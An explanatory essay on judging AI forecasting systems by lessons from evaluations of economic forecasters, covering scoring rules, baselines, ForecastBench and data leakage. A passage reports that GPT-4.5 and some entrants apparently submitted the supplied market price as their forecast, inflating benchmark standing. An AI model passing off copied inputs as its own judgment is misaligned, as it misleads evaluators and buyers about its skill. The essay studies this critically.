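# What the testing of economic forecasters teaches about judging AI forecasts

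## Economic forecasters, AI forecasters and how both are scored

Economic forecasters predict growth, inflation, unemployment and similar quantities. Central banks forecast to set interest rates, while commercial banks, consultancies and research institutes forecast for clients and for their own decisions. Many of these institutions have recorded dated forecasts for decades, and since the late 1960s economists have checked those forecasts against what happened. Through this work, economists developed tests for accuracy and bias, for whether forecasters use information sensibly, for whether they copy one another, and for how much averaging their forecasts helps.

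AI systems now make forecasts too. Most recent ones build on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, and give probabilities for political, economic and other events. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several of these systems level with superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant gap between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. These results raise the question of what someone must show to claim that an AI forecasts as well as experts.

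The governor of the Czech National Bank gave a lecture at Kyoto University titled *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank has since 2023 compared its economists' forecasts of GDP growth in the current quarter with a machine's, giving both the same data and the same forecasting day. The economists missed by 0.21 percentage points on average and the machine by 0.22. The machine was a random forest, which averages 1,000 simple forecasting models that each use a random part of the data. It was not a language model.

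The bank ran this comparison in real time, with the same information on both sides and a named group of experts. Many claims about AI have not been tested this well. But the comparison covers only about fifteen quarters, from 2023 to late 2026, few enough for luck to affect the result. The average miss of 0.22 points is also hard to judge without knowing how far a simple forecast, such as repeating the last published growth rate, would have missed in the same quarters. And the economists were combining all the bank's models with their own judgment, so their forecasts probably relied partly on machine learning too.

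### Who publishes economic forecasts

The longest records come from surveys. An organisation sends the same questionnaire to a panel of forecasters at regular intervals and publishes the answers, often as a consensus forecast, which is the panel's mean or median. In the table, the information on the two Surveys of Professional Forecasters comes from *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022), and the rest comes from a forum post, *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*.

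| Survey | Start | Run by | Frequency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livingston Survey | 1946 | Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia | June and December | United States, mainly 6 and 12 months ahead |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1968 | Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, since 1990 | Quarterly | United States, about 40 forecasters |
| Blue Chip Economic Indicators | 1976 | A commercial publisher | Monthly | United States, 50 or more forecasters |
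| Consensus Forecasts | 1989 | Consensus Economics | Monthly | Some 85 countries, more than 700 forecasters, up to 24 months ahead |
| ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1999 | European Central Bank | Quarterly | Euro area, just under 60 forecasters |

Central banks also make their own forecasts. The staff of the Federal Reserve Board prepare one before each meeting of the committee that sets US interest rates. They combine models with judgment and discussion, and use no poll of outsiders. Economists call this forecast the Greenbook, after the colour of its old cover, and the Federal Reserve releases it only after about five years. The Bank of England publishes its forecasts every quarter without that delay. From 1996 it drew its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands that widen into the future to show how uncertain its policymakers were.

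Nobody can test a forecast without a date and a definite target, and a researcher can learn very little about a forecaster from one forecast, even a precise one. The survey archives solve both problems. In each round of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, respondents forecast the current quarter and the next four, as well as the current and following year. They are anonymous, but each has an identification number, so a researcher can follow one forecaster through the years. The Philadelphia Fed sends out the questionnaire after the government's first estimate of the previous quarter's output, and since 1990 the answers have been due around the middle of the quarter, so a later reader knows roughly what information the respondents could have seen.

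The result is a grid, with survey dates down the side and target quarters along the top. Each column shows how the forecasts for a single quarter change as that quarter approaches. Each diagonal shows forecasts with the same horizon (the time between a forecast and the outcome it predicts), such as all those made a year ahead. Clements and colleagues point out that the panel gave eight successive forecasts of 2016 US inflation, the first with nearly two years to go and the last with just under a quarter.

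Economists studied the forecasts for which records were available. In the 1970s economists themselves polled a few forecasters, and one 1978 study used only three. In the bibliography of *The track record of survey-based macroeconomic forecasting*, studies of the Livingston Survey dominate in the 1980s, followed by studies of the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, then of Consensus Forecasts from about 2000. Each survey had to run for about a decade before there were enough outcomes to make its forecasts worth studying.

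The archives have gaps because panel members come and go and skip questions. When a forecaster changes firms, the identification number may follow the person or stay with the company. Little is known about how panel members produce their forecasts. In a one-off poll of the US panel, which the economist Tom Stark reported in 2013, most said they used a computer model and adjusted its results subjectively. Most of the European panel reported relying on judgment, though the use of models seems to be growing there.

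### How an AI forecasting system works

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes an AI forecaster as a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a "scaffold", a program that leads the model through a long research process. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail one such system, which they built at the investment firm Bridgewater.

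An AI forecasting system starts from a yes-or-no question with a deadline, for example whether Elon Musk's company xAI would release its model Grok 4 before the end of 2025. The language model cannot answer well from memory, because its knowledge stops at a cutoff date before its release. For OpenAI's o3, one of the models the Bridgewater team tested, the cutoff was 31 May 2024. On 27 June 2025 Musk announced that Grok 4 would come out just after 4 July, and the price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, jumped to an implied probability of 95 to 99%. A system that missed the announcement would have made its forecast without information that traders had.

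So the next stage is search. Older systems had the model write a few queries and fetched the results once. In the Bridgewater system, the model uses the results of each search to choose the next query, for as many rounds as necessary. It then reasons over the evidence in writing and gives a probability.

One run of this kind is unreliable. The agent may miss a key article or use the wrong base rate (how often events of that type happen), and because language models are partly random, it can answer the same question differently an hour later. The system therefore launches several agents, which research the question independently and each return a probability. A simple average of these probabilities is hard to beat. When the developers had a language model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, accuracy fell because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success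 with a supervisor agent, which looks for points on which the others disagree, runs searches to settle them and then produces a combined probability.

A last step adjusts that number by formula. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to hedge towards 50%, and they correct for it with Platt scaling, which works on the odds. If p is the probability that comes out of the supervisor and p′ the adjusted one, then

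log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b

Developers usually fit a and b to earlier questions with known answers. Any a above 1 pushes probabilities away from the middle. Setting a = 2 and b = 0, for instance, squares the odds, so 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) becomes 69% (2.25 to 1), and 90% becomes almost 99%. The US panel's most common method was to start with a statistical model and then apply judgment, whereas here the statistics come last.

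Other systems differ in detail. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi AI's system first breaks the question into sub-questions, then filters the information it finds for relevance and recency. It uses several models to make forecasts and another to weigh their reasoning. Some developers train their own forecasting models, and others use commercial ones.

### Three kinds of forecast and their scores

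A point forecast is a single number, such as growth of 2% next year. A probability forecast assigns a probability to an event, such as a 30% chance of a recession. A density forecast spreads probability over all the values a quantity might take. The two Surveys of Professional Forecasters collect densities as histograms. The questionnaire lists intervals for a quantity such as inflation, and the respondent divides 100% among them.

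For point forecasts everything starts from the forecast error, the outcome minus the forecast. A positive error means that the forecast was too low. Squaring the errors stops misses in opposite directions from cancelling, and the mean of the squares is the mean squared error. Its square root, the root mean squared error, is back in the units of the forecast. Take four forecasts of growth:

| Forecast (%) | Outcome (%) | Error | Squared error |
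|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 4.00 |

The squares add up to 5.25, their mean is about 1.31, and the root mean squared error is about 1.15 percentage points. The mean absolute error, which averages the misses without squaring them, is 0.875 percentage points. The one bad miss makes up about three quarters of the sum of squares, so the root mean squared error suits a user for whom one large surprise is worse than several small ones.

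The choice of score also affects what a forecaster should report. Suppose an economist sees a 90% chance that growth will be 2% and a 10% chance of a slump to −3%. Reporting the mean, 1.5%, gives the lowest squared error on average, even though it is neither of the possible outcomes. Absolute error is lowest on average if the economist reports the median, 2%. The surveys do not tell respondents which to give. When the European Central Bank first asked its panel, most said they reported means, but medians and modes became more common in later rounds. If a forecaster's errors do not average zero, the forecaster may therefore have made a mistake or may have been reporting something other than the mean.

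For yes-or-no events the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. The outcome o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The score for a probability p is (p − o)², and the score for a set of questions is the mean of their scores. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to something that happened, and 30% and 60% to two things that did not, gets 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, a mean of about 0.163. Answering 50% to everything gets 0.25.

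The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is q but reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right does not depend on the report. The first is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 50% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. A small change to the formula can remove the property. If the score were the absolute difference between p and o instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, and so could improve their expected score by exaggerating. The proof assumes that the forecaster wants the lowest expected score. Someone competing for a winner-take-all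 prize may do better with a riskier forecast than the one they believe.

The expected score of 0.21 for an honest 70% forecast also shows that Brier scores depend on how predictable the events are. A mediocre forecaster can score better on near-certainties than a perfectly informed one does on events that are close to a coin toss, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are a poor guide to who is better.

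Scores for density forecasts extend the same idea. One option, the quadratic probability score, adds up the squared gaps over all the intervals of the histogram. (With only two intervals it is twice the Brier score as defined above, which is why some older work uses a scale from 0 to 2.) The quadratic score ignores how near a miss was. If inflation turns out to be 2.4%, a forecaster who put 70% on the interval from 1 to 2% and 30% on 2 to 3% scores 0.98. A second forecaster who put 70% on inflation below 1% and 30% on 2 to 3% also scores 0.98, though the first was closer. The ranked probability score instead compares cumulative probabilities, the chance of being in or below each interval, and gives the first forecaster 0.49 and the second 0.98.

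### ForecastBench and FutureEval

Two ongoing benchmarks supply much of the evidence on AI forecasters. One of them, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), automatically issues new questions every two weeks, all about future events, so that no model can have met the answers in training. Dataset questions come from templates filled with regularly updated data, for example whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year than today. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The original rounds had 1,000 questions, half of them about pairs of events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes a later design with 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Both types count equally, and the Brier score is adjusted for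 the difficulty of the questions each forecaster answered. One leaderboard ranks models on their own, and another ranks systems with search, combinations of models or any other aid. The published scale has since changed. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes an index on which 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess.

FutureEval belongs to Metaculus, a forecasting platform with a large community of human forecasters. It runs the major models with one fixed prompt on most of the platform's open questions. It also holds tournaments, the main one every four months, in which outside developers enter their own bots for prizes. In each tournament, a team of professional forecasters answers around 100 of the questions so that the bots can be compared with humans. ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions, but FutureEval also includes multiple-choice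 questions and numeric ones, for which a bot must submit a whole probability distribution. FutureEval's scores compare the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome with the same figure for rivals on that question. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens loses 1 point under Brier and, in principle, an infinite amount under the logarithmic score.

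### Where the two settings differ

Panels of economic forecasters predict a few quantities repeatedly. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected forecasts of output growth a little over 230 times in 58 years, and a single fortnightly round of ForecastBench has more than 230 questions. The record of AI forecasts therefore grows much faster, but it consists largely of forecasts about events that happen only once.

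Bias is easier to see in repeated forecasts of the same quantity than in answers to one-off questions. If a panel's growth forecasts are too high five years running, the errors all have the same sign and the optimism is plain. With one-off questions the sign depends on the wording, since "will the ceasefire hold?" and "will the ceasefire collapse?" are the same question with the errors reversed. Scoring a yes-or-no question also ignores the size of a miss. If the question is whether inflation will exceed 3%, outcomes of 3.1% and 9% count the same, though the difference matters greatly to a central bank. Dataset questions are somewhat closer to economic forecasts, because many come from the same kinds of series that economists forecast, and a density forecast can answer any threshold question by adding up the probability above the threshold.

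Economic forecasters also tend to last longer than AI forecasters. A bank or institute may stay on a panel for decades, and its record is of some use even though its staff and models change. AI developers replace their models every few months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. Metaculus ranks a model only on forecasts from its first year, because accuracy tends to fall as the training data age, and ForecastBench waits 50 days before listing a newcomer on its main leaderboard. Economic forecasts commonly look two years ahead, and an AI system that makes one will usually be obsolete before the forecast can be scored.

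## The baselines a forecast must beat

A forecaster shows skill only by beating a baseline, which is a forecast that takes little effort to make or is already public. To judge an average error, such as the 0.22 percentage points of the Czech National Bank's machine, a researcher scores a baseline on the same outcomes and compares the two.

### Skill scores and Theil's U

The skill score compares the forecaster's mean squared error with the baseline's:

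skill score = 1 − (forecaster's mean squared error / baseline's mean squared error)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who matches the baseline scores 0. Anyone who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score, with no lower limit.

Economists often use Theil's U instead, named after the Dutch econometrician Henri Theil. It is the forecaster's root mean squared error divided by that of a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest known value. A U below 1 beats the no-change forecast. When no change is the baseline, the skill score equals 1 − U², so a U of 0.9 is a skill score of 0.19. (Theil also gave the name U to a different statistic, which lies between 0 and 1, so a reader has to check which one a paper uses.)

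Suppose one forecaster predicts inflation in a country where prices rise steadily and last year's rate was 2%, and another does so in a country where inflation is volatile and last year's rate was 4%.

| Year | Steady: outcome | Forecast | No change | Volatile: outcome | Forecast | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
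| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The forecaster in the steady country misses by 0.2 points every year, and the one in the volatile country by 2 points. But in the steady country, the no-change forecast has a mean squared error of 0.025, against the forecaster's 0.04. That gives a skill score of −0.6 and a U of 1.26, so a client would have done better using last year's figure. In the volatile country, the mean squared errors are 10.75 for no change and 4 for the forecaster. That gives a skill score of 0.63 and a U of 0.61, so a client would have done better using the forecaster, even though the errors were ten times as large as in the steady country.

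The same formula works with Brier scores, and the simplest serious baseline for them is the base rate. If a share r of events happen, someone who answers r to every question gets a Brier score of r(1 − r). If 5% of the events in a test happen, answering 5% every time scores 0.0475 without any knowledge of the individual questions. An AI system that scores 0.05 on this test has a skill score of 0.8 against a baseline of always answering 50%, but a slightly negative skill score against the base rate.

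Language models can also fail to beat the base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four versions of Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The base rate scored about 0.216, so their skill scores were only 0.11 to 0.15. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234, which is better than a constant 50% forecast but worse than the base rate.

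Li and colleagues calculated the base rate from the test questions, which made the baseline slightly too hard to beat, because no forecaster could have known that rate exactly in advance. In another way they made it too easy, by using one rate for all topics. A separate rate for each topic would have scored at least as well, and outcomes may be far more lopsided on weather questions than on sports questions. Some of the models' small margin over the baseline may also come from memory, since the paper lists training data from after June 2025 for three of the four Claude versions. But the best score came from Claude Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in March 2025.

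### Inflation forecasts against simple rules

Around 2000, many forecasts of US inflation relied on a version of the Phillips curve in which inflation rises when unemployment is below a particular rate, falls when it is above that rate, and otherwise holds steady. Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, compared such forecasts over the previous 15 years with a rule that uses no economic theory and simply predicts that inflation over the next year will be the same as over the last year. None of the forecasts was more accurate than the rule, and they predicted changes in inflation no better than a coin flip.

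*The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001), an account of this work for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the rule was 88% more accurate than the textbook model and at least 4% more accurate than a model built on an index of 85 economic indicators. The first figure presumably means that the textbook model's typical error was 1.88 times the rule's. The Federal Reserve staff, who added judgment to their models, did better than the textbook model and about as well as the rule. Their errors from 1984 to 1996 were 1.01 times the rule's.

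The textbook model failed because the relationship between unemployment and inflation had weakened. An unemployment rate of 4% predicted a rise in inflation of about one percentage point over the following year in data from 1960 to 1983, but about a quarter of a point in data from 1984 to 1999.

Those later years were also unusually calm, and Stock and Watson (2007) showed how much this matters in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* They tested a set of models on the years 1970 to 2004, using only data from before the date of each forecast. Their baseline was an autoregression, a model that predicts inflation from its own recent past. The figures below are for forecasts of average inflation over the next four quarters. The Phillips curve model's errors and the skill scores are calculated from the ratios that Stock and Watson report.

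| | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, root mean squared error | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment, root mean squared error | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Skill score of the Phillips curve model | 0.12 | −0.48 |
| Skill score of "same as last year" | −0.06 | 0.11 |

The Phillips curve model's errors fell by more than half, but its forecasts went from slightly better than the baseline's to worse. Inflation had become easier to forecast in absolute terms, but improving on a simple rule had become harder.

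Stock and Watson explain both changes by splitting inflation into a trend, which each quarter's shock moves permanently, and temporary noise. The typical size of the permanent shocks was nearly 1.5 percentage points from the 1970s to 1983 and less than 0.2 points after 1990, while the noise stayed about the same. When the trend moves a lot, the latest figure is more useful for predicting future inflation. Under their estimates for the 1970s, a forecaster should adjust the next forecast by about three quarters of the latest surprise, the gap between actual and forecast inflation. Under their estimates for 1984 to 2004, the share is about a third, and most of the rest is noise that should be averaged out. The "same as last year" forecast averages four quarters, which is close to the best method for forecasting a year ahead in the later period.

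At other horizons and in other periods, the rule is much weaker. For forecasts one quarter ahead from 1970 to 1983, its mean squared error was 1.95 times that of the autoregression. Even its advantage after 1984 could be luck, because the error ratios have standard errors of up to 0.20. A researcher who always uses the same naive rule will sometimes have a baseline that is too easy to beat. Stock and Watson therefore advise against any baseline with fixed parameters and suggest re-estimating a simple trend model on the latest ten years of data.

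The older record is more favorable to forecasters. *Has macro forecasting failed* compared forecasts with autoregressions and with several naive models, which projected the last known level, the last known change or a historical average. The forecasts had smaller errors than the naive models in every comparison.

Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, compared a large set of methods and found that surveys of forecasters also beat the models, often by a wide margin. They then drew a smooth "glide path" between two survey answers, the panel's estimate of inflation in the current quarter and its long-run forecast. If inflation is 4% now and the panel expects 2% in the long run, a straight path over eight quarters would pass through 3% after a year. The glide path was about as accurate as the panel's actual forecasts for the quarters in between, so the experts' advantage seems to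 come from knowing where inflation is now and where it will settle.

### The Bank of England's record

Large errors can also hide skill. UK inflation rose above 10% in 2022, and the Bank of England, like almost everyone, did not foresee it. In *Forecasting for monetary policy*, Coroneo (2025) compared the Bank's inflation forecasts from 2014 to 2023 with an autoregression and a random walk (the no-change forecast). The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

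| Horizon | Bank, 2014–18 | Random walk | Autoregression | Bank, 2019–23 | Random walk | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 4 quarters | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| 12 quarters | 0.88 | 2.23 | 1.35 | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

The Bank's average error one year ahead almost tripled, from 0.87 to 2.39 points. But the random walk's error more than doubled, so the Bank's error rose from 66% of the random walk's to 77%. The Bank still led during the inflation surge, but by less. Each half of the sample has only 20 quarters, and few of the leads are statistically secure. In the first half, only the leads for the current quarter and for eight quarters ahead held up under every way of weighing errors that Coroneo tried.

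The Bank's large lead over the random walk at 12 quarters in the first half is less impressive than it looks, because the Bank aims for inflation of 2% and its long-range forecasts stay close to that target, while a random walk carries any temporary rise or fall three years forward. A constant forecast of 2% would be a better baseline that far ahead, because it would test whether the Bank knew anything beyond its own target.

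Professional forecasters were much harder to beat. Coroneo compared the Bank's forecasts for 2004 to 2023 with those of about 30 forecasters whom the UK Treasury surveys. Accuracy did not differ significantly at horizons of one, two or four quarters, except that the Bank did better four quarters ahead under a score that penalizes forecasts more for being too high than for being too low. The sample has only one comparison a year, so the test could easily miss a modest difference.

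Chudik and Martínez García also found that, in the United States before the pandemic, private forecasts of consumer price inflation over the next four quarters from the Blue Chip survey were on average about as accurate as the Federal Reserve staff's. A published consensus is easy to look up, and it is about as accurate as the forecasts of institutions with large research staffs.

### The score for copying a market price

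Half of the questions on ForecastBench are market questions, and entrants on the tournament leaderboard receive a baseline with each one, either the market price or the crowd's forecast. The price is about ten days old by the time forecasts are due because, according to Karger and colleagues, the questions are written ten days ahead to leave time to survey human forecasters.

An entrant can therefore do well by submitting the market price it was given as its forecast. Bastani and colleagues noticed in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, seemed to be doing this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions and differed from it by a median of half a percentage point.

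How good a score does copying earn? Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post, worked it out from the benchmark's code and data. For each market question, ForecastBench takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Call the average of these differences d. A negative d means that the forecaster did better than that price. The benchmark then adds back C, the average Brier score of the due-date price over the whole pool of questions, and converts the sum into an index:

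index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

On 11 August 2026, C was 0.0769. A forecaster who submitted the due-date price on every question would have d = 0 and an index of 72.26. The price in the question is older and so less accurate. On 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price 0.0767. Ten days of news were worth 0.0076. Setting d to 0.0076 gives

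100 × (1 − √0.0845) = 70.93

which is the score for adding nothing to the price in the question. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50, it could pass for a considerable achievement.

The benchmark's own documents support most of this. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score is used to measure a question's difficulty and that the price is typically ten days old. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives the index formula. Adding back C is based on Dominus's reading of the code, but doing so converts the superforecasters' d of −0.0173 to an index of 75.6, which matches the published leaderboard.

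Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the due-date price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two entries had clear leads over the price: Cassi AI's system (d = −0.0220) and the superforecasters' median. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the analysis, so they are not simply the luckiest of 527. It is reasonable to think they add information to the market price, though the evidence is not strong.

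The test compared the 442 with the due-date price, which nobody received with the question, so the post is not quite right to describe them as worse than the price "they were handed". Against the easier standard of 70.93, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard (75%) scored no better than a copier. Against 72.26, 239 (88%) scored no better. The 527 entries also go back to 2024, so many are models that their developers have since replaced.

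The fair baseline of the two prices depends on what an entrant could look up. A model without search has only the old price. A system with search can find the live price on the due date, and Bastani and colleagues point out that it would do better to copy that one. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it scores tournament entries against the due-date price because those entries have tools.

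ForecastBench tests its standard models on the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus matched these runs and found that adding the price improved scores in 29 of 30 runs, with a median gain of 15.66 index points. Without the price, the models' median score was 51.5, barely above the score for always answering 50%. With the price, it was 68.1, still lower than if they had repeated the price unchanged. Almost all of the higher score came from the market, and the models' own changes to the price made their forecasts slightly worse.

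### Resemblance does not prove copying

A high correlation with the market has several possible causes. About half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster agrees with the market. Two well-informed forecasters who read the same news will also give similar answers. Correlation also doesn't measure whether forecasts are at the same level as prices, so a model that halved every price would have a correlation of exactly 1 with the market and very different forecasts. The 26 exact matches are better evidence about GPT-4.5 than the 0.994 correlation, because independent reasoning would rarely produce the market's exact price that many times.

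The evidence on outside entrants is weaker still. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts correlated above 0.95 with the market price, and that one anonymous entrant was within half a point of that price on 67% of questions. These teams do not publish their prompts, so they may have repeated the price given in the question, looked up a newer one, or reached a similar figure on their own.

A good forecaster should take the market seriously, so using its price is not a fault. The superforecasters also had the price on all 90 of their market questions, and some of their written explanations start from it and then argue for or against a change. But the price is free, so a buyer of forecasts needs to know how much the forecaster adds to it.

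Subtracting the price's score from each forecaster's score shows who did better than the price, since those forecasters end up above zero. The ranking doesn't change. As *Beyond Brier* points out, the price's score on a question is the same for every forecaster, so subtracting it shifts all their scores by the same amount.

### Why the published index drifts

The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and have not changed them since. In April 2026, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, correctly gave the superforecasters' index on market questions as 80.3. By August the index had fallen to 75.6.

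The fall comes from C, which rose by about 37% in four months as new questions resolved and the pool became harder for the market to predict. The superforecasters' d stayed at −0.0173, but the index adds C before taking the root, so everyone's index fell. The score for submitting the due-date price dropped from 76.31 to 72.26. Even the superforecasters' lead over that price shrank on the index, from 3.99 points to 3.34, though nothing about their forecasts or the outcomes had changed. Index values from April and August are therefore not comparable, although values of d are.

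Even d depends somewhat on the mix of questions. Dominus sorted the forecasts by how close the price was to 50% and found that the average entrant does best relative to the market where the market is least certain. The difference between the groups where the market was most and least certain was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin. Among the stronger entrants the difference was 0.013, and adjusting the superforecasters' result for their questions changed it by 0.0006. The effect could be larger for an entrant with an unusual set of questions.

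### Choosing a baseline for an AI forecaster

The right baseline depends on what someone claims for the system.

| Claim about the AI system | Baseline |
|---|---|
| It can forecast an economic series | No change |
| It can judge one-off events | The base rate for that kind of event |
| It gets more from the data than standard methods do | A simple statistical model |
| It knows something that traders do not | The market price at the time of the forecast |
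| It is as good as professional economists | The latest consensus forecast |

A researcher can turn a no-change forecast into a probability for a yes-or-no question by looking at how much the series changed over past periods of the same length. Suppose inflation is 2.6% and the question is whether it will be above 3% in a year. If inflation rose by more than 0.4 points in 5 of the last 20 years, the no-change baseline is 25%. Many of ForecastBench's dataset questions ask whether a series will rise, and this method gives each of them its own baseline. A constant 50% baseline would make any model that had looked at the history seem more skilled than it is.

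For one-off events, the base rate should come from earlier questions of the same type, so that a forecaster could have used it at the time. Beating this low baseline shows only that a system extracted some useful information from the question, which is far less than expertise.

A statistical model is a harder test, and it need not be large. Cooper, Olivei and Rhodenhiser forecast US growth and unemployment from a few basic variables, and their results were reasonably accurate compared with those of private forecasters and the Federal Reserve, both from 1984 to 2019 and after the pandemic. If an AI system with thousands of data series cannot beat a model of this size, the extra data have not helped. The developer should re-estimate the baseline model as new figures arrive because, as Stock and Watson point out, a rule that suits one decade can be a weak baseline in the next.

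Market prices and consensus forecasts already contain other people's work, which makes them the hardest baselines to beat and the most useful ones for a buyer. An AI forecast made on Friday should be compared with Friday's price, and a system that forecasts three weeks after a survey closed has had three weeks of news that the panel lacked. If the system received the price or the consensus as an input, matching it shows only that the system didn't make it worse, so the developer has to show an improvement. Economists have a stricter test, called encompassing, for whether a forecast adds anything useful when combined with the baseline. If the system matched the price without seeing it, that would be a strong result, because it would have reproduced the information in the price from other sources.

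Developers should also name the baseline before the results are in. In 2019 to 2023, the Bank of England's forecasts at 12 quarters ahead beat the random walk but narrowly lost to the autoregression, so someone choosing the baseline afterwards could have reported either a success or a failure.

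## Testing with only the information available at the time

A forecast and its baseline must both use only information available on the day of the forecast. Otherwise the test measures hindsight as well as skill. The Czech National Bank met this condition by recording its economists' forecasts and the machine's in real time. Much research on AI forecasters instead relies on backtests, which use questions whose answers are already known. Information from after the forecast date can then reach the forecaster, a problem known as leakage.

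Economists have long backtested their own models. They estimate a model on data up to a certain quarter, make a forecast, add the next quarter's data and repeat. This works because re-estimating a statistical model on a shorter sample takes little computation. Retraining a large language model takes far more, and a researcher cannot remove the later years from a model that its developer has already trained on text from the whole period up to its cutoff date.

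### Revised data and vintages

Even a simple statistical model can benefit from hindsight, because governments revise their figures. In January 2009 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that output had fallen at an annual rate of 3.8% in the last quarter of 2008. A month later its estimate was 6.2%, and in 2011 it was 8.9%. A researcher who uses today's data to test how a model would have forecast in early 2009 therefore gives it data showing a far deeper slump than the official figures showed at the time.

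Researchers can fix this by using vintages, which are data series as they stood on a given date. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built a collection of U.S. vintages, the Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists, which the Philadelphia Fed maintains. It has a vintage for each quarter since late 1965, so a researcher can give a model, or a no-change baseline, the same figures that forecasters had at the time.

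The researcher must still choose which vintage counts as the outcome. Suppose a forecaster had predicted a fall of 4% for that quarter of 2008. The error is +0.2 points measured against the first estimate, which makes the forecast slightly too gloomy, but −4.9 points measured against the 2011 figure, which makes it far too optimistic. The first release comes soon and uses the definitions that forecasters had in mind. Later figures are better estimates of what happened, but they also reflect changes of method that nobody was trying to predict. Many researchers use an early release, and either choice is defensible if they make it in advance. Yes-or-no questions also need a chosen vintage, because the answer to "Did output fall by more than 5%?" was no on the first release and yes a month later.

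Language models mix these vintages. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first published figure for US growth in each quarter and compared its answers for 1980 to 2019 with the published data. The answers were best described as a weighted average, with about two thirds of the weight on the first release and one third on the revised figure. A model asked to forecast as if it were 2008 may therefore use data that include later revisions.

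Crane and colleagues also found signs that the model's answers for one quarter drew on information from the next. They told the model to use no later information, then compared its answers with the following quarter's surprise, which is actual growth minus the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. With current and past growth held constant, a surprise of one percentage point went with an answer 0.16 points higher in data since 1990, excluding 2020, and 0.27 points higher in data from 1960 to 1989. The link disappeared without those controls, and they call the evidence preliminary.

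### Outcomes memorised in training

A model can often recall the outcome. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the value. The model's stated knowledge cutoff is October 2023. The table gives its mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Series | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
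|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |

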